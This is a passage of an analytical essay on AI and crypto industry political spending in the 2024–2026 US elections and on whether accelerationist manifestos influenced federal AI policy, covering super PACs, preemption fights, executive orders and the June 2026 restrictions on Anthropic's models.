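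He also points out that Andreessen has sat for years on the board of Meta, which he calls the most "anti-little tech company around". As a director, Andreessen has a legal duty to Meta's shareholders, who benefit if no startup replaces it. He could answer that Meta's interests sometimes coincide with those of startups, since Meta let them download its Llama models for free. The interests of big and small companies coincide most closely when one buys the other. Andreessen's firm invested $250,000 in Instagram, and its stake was worth about $78 million when Facebook agreed to buy the company in 2012, while Andreessen was on Facebook's board. The deal was excellent for Instagram's founders and investors, but it removed the startup most likely to challenge Facebook.

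The two founders' political support diverged somewhat in October 2024, when Horowitz told employees that he and his wife would also give a significant sum to groups supporting Kamala Harris. Friendship was apparently a motive, as the couple had known Harris for more than ten years.

### Crypto writes the playbook

Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. The crypto industry's super PAC is Fairshake. Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds* estimates that Andreessen personally gave the industry's fund $40 million to $50 million and Horowitz another $40 million, with more coming from the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple. Real estate, the second-biggest industry by this measure, raised only $20 million in total. The post finds no explanation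 for why oil or defence companies had never tried the same thing.

Fairshake spends fairly small sums supporting many friendly candidates in both parties and very large sums opposing a few critics. In 2024 it spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California, on advertisements that didn't mention crypto. It spent about $40 million to defeat Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. After Brown lost, Fairshake said he was leaving the Senate "thanks to our efforts". Brian Armstrong of Coinbase said that being anti-crypto was "a good way to end your career".

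Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who now runs a technology trade group, told News Times (2026) that the technology industry's old strategy had been "just 'leave us alone'". He thinks the industry learned from crypto that nothing can replace political power.

### Leading the Future and its opponents

AI investors copied the crypto industry's method in August 2025. Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the AI search company Perplexity, and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale launched a political network called Leading the Future with more than $100 million, as Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* reported. They wanted light regulation and one set of national rules that would override state laws. The network planned to begin in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, according to Fortune (2025). It has one arm for Democrats, called Think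 Big, and one for Republicans, called American Mission.

The main super PAC has a long list of backers, but four people supplied more than 99% of the money it had raised by the end of March 2026. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists a total of $75.54 million, including $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz and $12.5 million each from Brockman and his wife Anna. Perplexity had given $100,000.

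Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), published that April, reported that the network itself had announced a larger total of more than $140 million, including its affiliates. Public filings show much less. Citation Needed's tracker, which also covers the autumn, lists $80.8 million raised. Part of the difference may be money for Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that campaigns against stricter rules and doesn't have to name its donors.

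Brockman is president of OpenAI, one of the most valuable private companies in the world, so he is an odd partner for Andreessen, a defender of Little Tech. In 2023 Andreessen warned of "bootleggers", chief executives of AI companies who would use regulation to keep startups out. He can argue that he and Brockman are asking for fewer rules, which would keep the market open to everyone. But Andreessen Horowitz also owns a stake in OpenAI, so it profits whether OpenAI or its small rivals do well.

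The opposing network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and wants states to be able to keep making their own AI laws until Congress passes adequate ones. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, helped found it. In February 2026 OpenAI's rival Anthropic announced $20 million for the affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action (WYSU, 2026). According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network himself. Such a condition has a limited effect, because a gift that pays for a group's other work leaves its other donors' money free for elections.

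Carson knew that his side would have less to spend. "We have $50 million and 85% of the public sentiment," he told NOTUS. He said the other side had $100 million and 15%, and asked which position anyone would rather be in.

### The fight over Alex Bores

The two networks fought each other directly in one race, the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. State assembly member Alex Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law that requires developers of the most advanced AI to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Jenkins (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, notes that the AI groups' spending followed three years of states leading on AI regulation.

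The choice of target fits poorly with the Little Tech Agenda, because the law's main duties fall on the few companies that build the most advanced models, and nearly all startups are exempt. The firm's best argument is that the law sets a precedent. If fifty states each write their own AI law, a small company with no lawyers will struggle most to comply, even if the first few laws exempt it.

Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. Pro-safety groups, including Public First's, spent about $19 million to support him, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Some advertisements in Manhattan were about AI, which was unusual for these networks. But Leading the Future also attacked Bores's past employment at Palantir because of the company's work for ICE, even though Lonsdale, one of the network's founding backers, co-founded Palantir.

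On 23 June, Bores lost to another assembly member, Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had been the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, had backed him with $10 million. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, he told the two big AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them, and he promised to pursue much the same regulation as Bores.

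Leading the Future wanted Bores to lose, and he did, but the winner does not share its views. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future is signalling that it will target anyone who writes an AI law without consulting the industry, and Public First that it will help them. A state legislator could conclude from the figures that writing an AI law drew more than twice as much money in support of Bores as against him, but would also notice that he lost. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) judged that the primaries had not silenced the candidates who wanted regulation, and that the spending had made AI a more visible issue.

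### Advertisements about something else

Elsewhere, the AI networks rarely mentioned AI. In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm ran an advertisement praising House candidate Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" and "Trump conservative". The line closest to its sponsors' business was about investing in technology to "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Two weeks after the Texas primary, AI and crypto groups promised Illinois Democrats to stand up to Trump, in advertisements and leaflets that only occasionally alluded to either industry. Fortune (2026) noted that the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC does the same thing.

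This is consistent with the promise to ignore party and every other issue. It also means the campaigns made little attempt to persuade voters of anything in the manifestos. A Texan who voted for Gober because of that advertisement was voting for Trump's programme, so Congress can't tell from the result what that voter thinks about AI.

The networks had good reason to avoid the subject, because most Americans disagree with the Manifesto about it. In a Gallup poll that NOTUS cites, 80% supported AI safety even if it meant slower development. The question didn't include the possible downsides of delay, such as later cures or a Chinese lead, and some people might have answered differently if it had. But Andreessen has spent years emphasizing those downsides, and the result suggests he has persuaded few people outside his industry. In March 2026, 57% of voters told NBC News that AI's risks outweighed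 its benefits.

Carson's 85% is therefore close to the truth, but few of those people base their vote on AI. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues in 2026. Rogelberg reports that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th. When most people agree on something but don't care much about it, a small group with a lot of money has room to get its way if it avoids attention, but the $27 million spent in Manhattan attracted it.

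People care more about data centres planned near them. In November 2026, voters backed restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026), and Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Campaigners mostly put such measures on the ballot where they expect to win, so these results overstate national opposition. People who vote against a data centre may be objecting to electricity bills or noise, but they are still voting against the Manifesto's goal of more energy and more intelligence as fast as possible.

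### The results of November 2026

Crypto and AI groups together spent about $250 million on the congressional elections, according to White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. Crypto accounted for roughly two-thirds of that. The two industries share some donors but ran very different campaigns:

| | Crypto groups | AI groups |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | About $170 million | $79 million |
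| Largest general-election bet | $64 million on the Ohio Senate race, lost | $4.8 million on the South Carolina Senate race, lost |
| Safe races | Fairshake's side won 74 of 74 | Received most of Leading the Future's general-election money |
| Competitive races | Fairshake's side won 10 of 18 | Only 5% of the two main networks' spending went to competitive general elections, as of late October |

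Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White's count is slightly lower, and she separates the races by how close they looked beforehand. Fairshake's candidates were nearly certain to win the safe races whether or not it spent anything. In the competitive races they won little more than half the time, and about half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent backed losers. The worst result was in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown ran for the state's other Senate seat and won, although the crypto groups spent even more against him than they had in 2024.

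Giving money to candidates who are certain to win can still be useful. White thinks Fairshake does it to reward loyalty as well as to improve its statistics, and a member of Congress may well return a donor's call sooner than a stranger's. But if Fairshake gives for loyalty and access, its success depends on what those members do in office, which its win rate doesn't measure.

The AI networks' results make the problem with win rates even clearer. By July 2026, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, and only one had lost. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only with Bores. These figures come from a CNBC report on Rep. Lieu's website. The two groups wanted opposite things from Congress, yet both won nearly everywhere. That was possible only because they mostly backed different candidates who were likely to win anyway.

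Leading the Future had planned to spend $125 million on the elections (Axios, *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season*, 2026). The tracker records $37.6 million of campaign spending. The group put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank (Stan, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). That losing bet was on Darline Graham, a Republican whose Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline". In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

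Sledge attributes the retreat from competitive races to public anger at AI, and quotes campaign-finance experts who agree. That anger is probably part of the reason, but a single-issue group has other reasons to spend in primaries. In a safe seat, the primary decides who goes to Congress, fewer people vote in it than in the general election, and voters can't simply choose by party.

The November results can hardly have been a vote against light regulation, because most of the Republicans whom either AI camp had backed in close races lost. Public First nonetheless called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". It had one good example in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against the Republican Gabe Evans, and the Democrat Manny Rutinel unseated him. But it had also spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, and he then lost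 the general election, according to the race-by-race list in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

### What a Democratic landslide hides

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, which makes the effect of the money very hard to judge. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Fairshake and its two affiliates spent about $75 million supporting Republicans and $30 million supporting Democrats. Fairshake backed the Republican in all four of its competitive general-election races and won only in Nebraska. Almost any group that backed Republicans in close races that year would have a bad record, even if its advertisements worked very well. The Republican in Ohio, for example, might have lost by more without the $64 million.

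The "competitive" label is also less reliable than it looks, because White's tracker uses ratings that forecasters made in October. According to Yglesias (2026), in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, the country turned out to be just over four points more Democratic than public information had suggested. Many races that looked even were therefore already leaning towards the Democrats, so the donors had unknowingly backed underdogs.

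AI wasn't the main reason for the landslide either. Vice President JD Vance and Tazelaar (2026), in *The Year of the Veteran*, both attributed the result to voters' anger that the war with Iran had raised petrol and grocery prices. Tazelaar has an interest in this explanation because he works for a group that had campaigned against the war all year, but Vance had no such interest.

Primaries are a better test, because a swing from one party to the other can't decide them. White's figures imply that Fairshake's side won nine of its fourteen competitive contests outside the general election. Crypto groups spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and run-offs, and $30.8 million of it backed winners, which is about the same share. That is better than chance, though the groups may have been good at picking strong candidates. The result also fits Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's 2018 review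 of 49 field experiments on American campaigns. They found that contact and advertising had effects in primaries but changed almost nobody's choice in general elections, where most people vote for their party.

If that is right, Fairshake's 2024 success also needs reassessing. Trump carried Ohio by 11 points that year, and Sherrod Brown lost by less than four. Brown did much better than his party's presidential candidate even though the industry spent $40 million against him. Two years later, he won against $64 million. The obvious difference between the two elections is the national mood, and Fairshake probably didn't deserve the credit for Brown's loss or all of the embarrassment over his win. But politicians had believed that Fairshake beat him in 2024. White argues that much of the industry's influence in Congress came from members' fear of being its next target, and they now have less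 reason to be afraid. The crypto groups still have about $90 million left, which could change members' minds.

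## Have the manifestos changed public policy?

In 2025 federal AI policy looked a lot like what Andreessen had asked for two years earlier. President Trump cancelled Biden's AI order, Vice President Vance told world leaders to worry less about safety, and the White House tried to stop states from regulating AI. But these policies may have had nothing to do with the Manifesto. Republicans disliked regulation long before it was published, and companies with billions of dollars at stake were lobbying for much the same things.

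A claim of influence is more credible if it passes four tests:

1. The text came before the policy.
2. Its authors had access to the people who made the decision.
3. The policy repeats a demand or phrase that is distinctive to the text.
4. Other causes, such as lobbying, rivalry with China or party ideology, don't explain the policy as well.

The first test is sometimes enough on its own. Honduras amended its constitution to allow privately run zones more than nine years before Srinivasan published *The Network State*, so the book can't be the reason. Access is a more awkward test because it is better evidence of an author's influence than of a text's. Someone who has dinner with a presidential candidate can make requests in person, and the candidate needn't read 5,000 words. The third test therefore matters most for the texts themselves.

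| Policy | Did a manifesto come first? | Did its authors have access? | Does the policy repeat something distinctive? | What else explains it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican platform's promise to repeal Biden's AI order, July 2024 | Yes, but Trump made the promise months before he had dinner with the investors | Yes | No | Republican complaints about Biden and censorship |
| Trump's AI order, January 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | A campaign promise |
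| Vance's Paris speech, February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Partly: a warning about big companies that ask for regulation | His own career and earlier opinions |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Partly: support for open models that startups can use | Competition with China |
| Preemption of state AI laws, 2025 | No, none made this demand | Yes | No | Industry lobbying |

### The platform promise

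Andreessen and Horowitz came closest to claiming influence over the Republican platform. Andreessen said they had "confirmed" its promise on AI with Trump at dinner. Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI-safety order* (2024) reported that the platform promised to repeal Biden's order and support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

At first, the timing suggests that the dinner might have influenced the platform. Horowitz and Andreessen released their podcast on 16 July 2024 and discussed the 13 July shooting, so they recorded it between those dates. Andreessen said the dinner was ten days earlier, which puts it between 3 and 6 July. The party's executive committee voted to adopt the platform on 8 July, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. The investors therefore met Trump just before the vote, when the platform's wording could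 still change.

But Trump had made the promise seven months earlier. At a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, in December 2023, he said he would "cancel" Biden's order and ban the use of AI to censor Americans "on day one", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*. He had already made both the repeal and free speech pledges, so the dinner could have affected at most their wording.

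Trump's pledge at the rally did not include the phrase "human flourishing." The Center for AI Policy's *How to Advance 'Human Flourishing' in the GOP's Approach to AI* (2024) suggested that the phrase may have come from the Vatican or the Chicago school of economics. Jason Crawford's techno-humanists use it too. Because the phrase is so widely used, its appearance isn't evidence of any particular group's influence.

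The case that the Manifesto led to the repeal is even weaker. Andreessen published it two weeks before Biden signed the order, so he couldn't have called for its repeal. He had warned in June 2023 that governments and activists would try to control what AI may say, which is close to Trump's complaint. But Trump already had reason to care about the subject, because Twitter and Facebook had both banned him in 2021.

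A source at a technology trade association told Defense One that many of the order's deadlines had already passed, and that the promised repeal would probably change little except AI developers' duty to report to the government.

### The January order and the investors in office

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office and signed a replacement three days later. The replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It also called for AI systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and credited America's lead to free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurs. That explanation of America's lead is consistent with Andreessen's views, but also with those of almost any Republican since Reagan.

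When Andreessen spoke to the Hoover Institution after the election, he was spending half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, advising Trump, Elon Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy. But the order did what Trump had promised in Iowa, so it's hard to say what the advice added.

The order probably mattered more for the power it gave to one investor, David Sacks. It required Sacks, as Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, and two other officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan within 180 days. Fortune (2024) reported that, as a part-time "special government employee", Sacks could work up to 130 days a year without selling or publicly disclosing his assets, though conflict-of-interest rules still applied. He and his firm did sell more than $200 million in crypto-related assets, according to a March 2025 White House memo. Sriram Krishnan, until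 recently a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, became a senior policy adviser on AI.

Investors gained more from the two men's time in office than the order's general language suggests. In May 2025 the administration dropped a Biden rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. In July Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which set federal rules for stablecoins, cryptocurrencies meant to hold a fixed value such as one dollar. Sacks had promoted the act, and the crypto industry badly wanted it. It was perhaps the investors' clearest victory, but the Manifesto played no part in it, since Andreessen never mentions crypto there. "The Little Tech Agenda" criticizes crypto regulators, but by the time it was published the industry was already spending heavily on elections.

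In December the administration also decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, which Rozenshtein, Frazier and Kraus discussed in *Scaling Laws* alongside the fight over state laws. Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That may be right, but selling the chips is an odd way to pursue Andreessen's "We win, they lose", and it serves Nvidia's interests better than the goals of any of the manifestos.

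Appointments like these are good evidence that a group of people gained influence, but they do little to show that the manifestos had any effect. Sacks wrote none of the seven, and he had hosted a fundraiser for Trump, which is another possible reason for his appointment.

### Vance in Paris

Vance's speech at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 comes closest to echoing the manifestos. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety", and set out four priorities: American leadership, light regulation, AI without ideological bias, and growth that helps workers (Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025)). In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute welcomed the speech as a reversal of earlier summits, where governments had focused on danger.

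One passage of Vance's Paris speech closely follows Andreessen's argument about bootleggers. Vance said that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent, according to Kowatek's *In Paris, JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech supremacy*. Most politicians who oppose regulation say that it costs too much. Vance's argument that large AI companies want regulation because it protects them is less common, and Andreessen had published it 20 months earlier.

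Vance could have come to the argument in other ways. The economist Bruce Yandle had told the story of the Baptists and the bootleggers in 1983. Vance had worked in venture capital, including for Peter Thiel, and had made a similar point about AI companies at a Senate hearing in July 2024. He may have got the argument from Andreessen, from Thiel or from his own investing experience, and nothing in the speech shows which.

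Five weeks later, Vance gave the opening speech at Andreessen Horowitz's American Dynamism Summit in Washington (Mathews, 2025, *JD Vance has a message for Silicon Valley*). He mentioned a journalist who had seen a conflict in the Paris speech between the "techno-optimists" and the "populist right" in Trump's coalition. Vance called himself "a proud member of both tribes" and said the conflict wasn't inevitable. The word "techno-optimist" is older than the Manifesto, but Andreessen probably did more than anyone to make it the name of a political faction. That changed how people in Washington talked, though the change is hard to connect to a particular decision.

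### The AI Action Plan

The administration published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It lists more than 90 actions, including faster permits for data centres and power plants. The introduction, signed by Sacks and two other officials, says that America needs to "Build, Baby, Build!" The phrase recalls Andreessen's "It's time to build" but is much closer to the Republican slogan "Drill, baby, drill".

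The plan's support for open models matches the manifestos more closely. In June 2023, Andreessen asked governments to let open-source AI spread without barriers. The plan encourages open models partly because startups can use them without depending on the developer of a closed model, which is almost exactly the Little Tech argument. A former partner at Andreessen's firm was also advising on AI policy at the time.

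Even here, other causes explain much of the policy. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released an open model nearly as good as the best American ones, and officials worried that the world would build on Chinese AI. The policy also had a precedent under Biden, whose Commerce Department had recommended in July 2024 against restricting open models for the time being. Andreessen's argument probably helped shape the reasons officials gave, but they might well have supported open models without him.

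Other parts of the plan conflict with a strict reading of the Manifesto. They call for federal experts to test the most advanced models for national security risks, for research into making AI easier to understand and control, and for better screening of customers who order synthetic DNA. These are all forms of "risk management", which Andreessen includes in his list of enemies.

### Preemption

AI investors' main goal in Congress was preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. The manifestos don't ask for it. The text most likely to have inspired the first attempt at preemption is a May 2024 proposal by Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute for a "learning period moratorium" on AI regulation. Thierer, a free-market policy analyst, was writing for legislators rather than founders.

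In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a tax and spending bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because supporters such as Ted Cruz voted with the majority after a compromise collapsed. But the ban failed despite the backing of the White House and much of the industry.

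Sacks and his allies then tried to act without Congress. A draft executive order against state AI laws leaked in November. Nguyen's Verge article, *David Sacks tried to kill state AI laws*, described it as Sacks's attempt to become the gatekeeper of American AI policy. Supporters also failed to get preemption into the annual defence bill. Trump signed a version of the order on 11 December, directing the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The Contrarian's *The Great AI Sellout* argues that Trump has no authority to override state laws alone. That is mostly right, since preemption normally has to come from Congress or the Constitution, but a president can order lawsuits, which are expensive to fight. In 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

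Lobbying explains federal preemption of state AI laws better than philosophy does, since a company that has to obey fifty different laws has a practical reason to want them preempted. Preemption even fits badly with some of the philosophy. The founders of e/acc argue that a society adapts faster when many people try different things, and fifty states with different AI laws would seem to be an example.

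### The phone call in May 2026

The investors' formal access was greatest in the spring of 2026. Sacks left his post in March after using up his days as a special government employee, but he became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers. The Daily Signal reported that Andreessen joined the same council, along with Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

Policy began to move away from the manifestos almost at once. Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, frightened officials. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120. Officials then drafted an order that would let developers voluntarily give the government their most advanced models up to 90 days before release.

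Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May in front of technology executives. The White House cancelled the signing about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already in the air. Sacks had telephoned Trump that morning "unbeknownst to anybody", according to an official quoted in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Musk and Zuckerberg had also spoken to Trump. Days earlier, Sacks had attended briefings on the order and reportedly indicated that he wouldn't oppose it (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). On the call, he told Trump that voluntary testing would become a licensing system in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

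This is the best evidence that accelerationist ideas affected a decision. Semafor reported that the callers succeeded because they could appeal to an "accelerationist crowd" on the National Economic Council and in Vance's office. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted". Officials who already saw AI policy as a contest between accelerationists and doomers were presumably easier to persuade, and the manifestos helped popularise that view.

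Money and rivalry were also involved, since Anthropic and OpenAI supported the order and Musk and Zuckerberg run competing AI companies. Musk had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, so he is a poor example of someone acting on accelerationist principles.

Trump signed the order without a ceremony on 2 June, 12 days later. The accelerationists had shortened its voluntary review of models. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) found two notable differences from the May draft. The government would get up to 30 days with a model instead of 90, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and the Commerce Secretary would be among the officials consulted. Sacks praised the signed order because it "expressly forbids" a new licensing system, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). But the leaked draft he had helped to stop, which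 Frazier and Rozenshtein quote, contained the same disclaimer.

They may not have gained even that much. In the official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the 30 days run until a developer releases the model to "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Just Security points out that these partners could then have exclusive access to the model indefinitely before its public release.

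### The restrictions of June

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone. The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning trick them into ignoring their safeguards. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's position. The firm described the directive as the first known American use of export controls for this sort of purpose.

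Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order that included a disclaimer against licensing new AI models. But the disclaimer says only that nothing in that section of the order authorises licensing, and the Commerce Department used a different power. Accelerationists therefore could not rely on the disclaimer to keep a product on the market, because a government can remove one without a licensing system.

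The restrictions didn't last long. In late June the department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it relaxed the controls on both models. At the same time, and possibly in return, Anthropic said it would give federal authorities its most advanced models to test before release. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common system for judging jailbreaks (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

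Anthropic's relations with the administration were already terrible. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon had designated it a "supply-chain risk". In May, Kahn noted that officials were scrutinising Anthropic's plans more closely than OpenAI's, although OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos. So the June order might have been partly a punishment. But dislike of Anthropic can't explain all of the government's actions, because the government also made OpenAI limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, according to a CNN report that Masnick cites, and it pressed Meta to accept reviews.

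The manifesto writers had done well on the first two tests by this time. Their texts were years old, and Andreessen was an official adviser to the president. Yet the administration acted against AI companies in a way Biden never had, because it decided that their models threatened national security. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* takes the word "decel" from the movement, which uses it as an insult for someone who wants to slow technology down.

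### Was it about access or policy?

Masnick thinks the two investors were really concerned with access, not policy. In May, he compared Trump's oversight of AI with Biden's in Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026), and he later took the investors' silence about the June restrictions as confirmation.

Andreessen gave a different account in an interview with The Free Press after the 2024 election, saying that Biden had tried to control AI. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative media watchdog, quotes his recollection of meetings in which Biden's officials said AI would be "a game of two or three big companies", which the government would protect from competition and, in return, dictate what they did. His account depends on his memory of private conversations, but if officials said this, he had a strong reason to oppose them as a startup investor.

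Andreessen had a strong philosophical reason to object in 2026, when federal officials were deciding who could use the best models and four of the largest AI companies were working on common rules with the government's approval. He also had a financial reason to object to the limits on GPT-5.6, because his firm owns part of OpenAI. On 16 July his firm instead re-released a 2025 conversation with Sacks in *Replay 2025* (Horowitz, Andreessen and colleagues, 2026). One of its topics is "permissionless innovation", the freedom to launch a product without asking the government first.

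Masnick's explanation fits this silence better than Andreessen's account. But Masnick goes too far in saying that policy was never the point. Trump gave the investors much of what they had asked for on crypto, and he didn't pursue Biden's tax on unrealised gains. An investor who cared about all these subjects could dislike the June restrictions and still think he had chosen the right candidate. Sacks, at least, did act on AI policy, and risked annoying several cabinet members to do it. He was still arguing in August, when, Fortune reported, he accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

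### Trump in the autumn, and the new bills

Trump didn't settle on a position in the months that followed. The Associated Press reported on 14 September that he had called the fear that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax". Three weeks later he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under his national intelligence director. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

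Andreessen would agree with the first and last of these statements, but Trump consistently cited rivalry with China as his reason for caution about regulation. He did so when he cancelled the May signing and, as Horowitz remembered it, at the dinner in 2024. Andreessen also makes this argument, but American politicians of both parties have made it about many technologies, so it fails the test of being distinctive.

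Trump was under pressure from his own supporters to regulate AI instead. More than 60 prominent supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter in May asking him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for regulation, 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security.

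Congress has moved further from the manifestos than Trump has. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that members had put forward by 4 December. All three would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

| Proposal | Sponsor | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Evaluations of advanced models, but no binding federal safety standards |
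| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies, liability for harm to third parties, and a power to require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act would create the compulsory licensing that Sacks had warned Trump about, and the SAFE AI Act would let officials order the "deceleration" that Andreessen called murder. The investors are also further from their main legislative goal of overriding state AI laws. A bipartisan draft in June would have temporarily overridden some of these laws, according to Pillsbury, but none of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. The Democrats who take control of Congress in January may pass one of these proposals, but enacting it would require Trump's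 signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.
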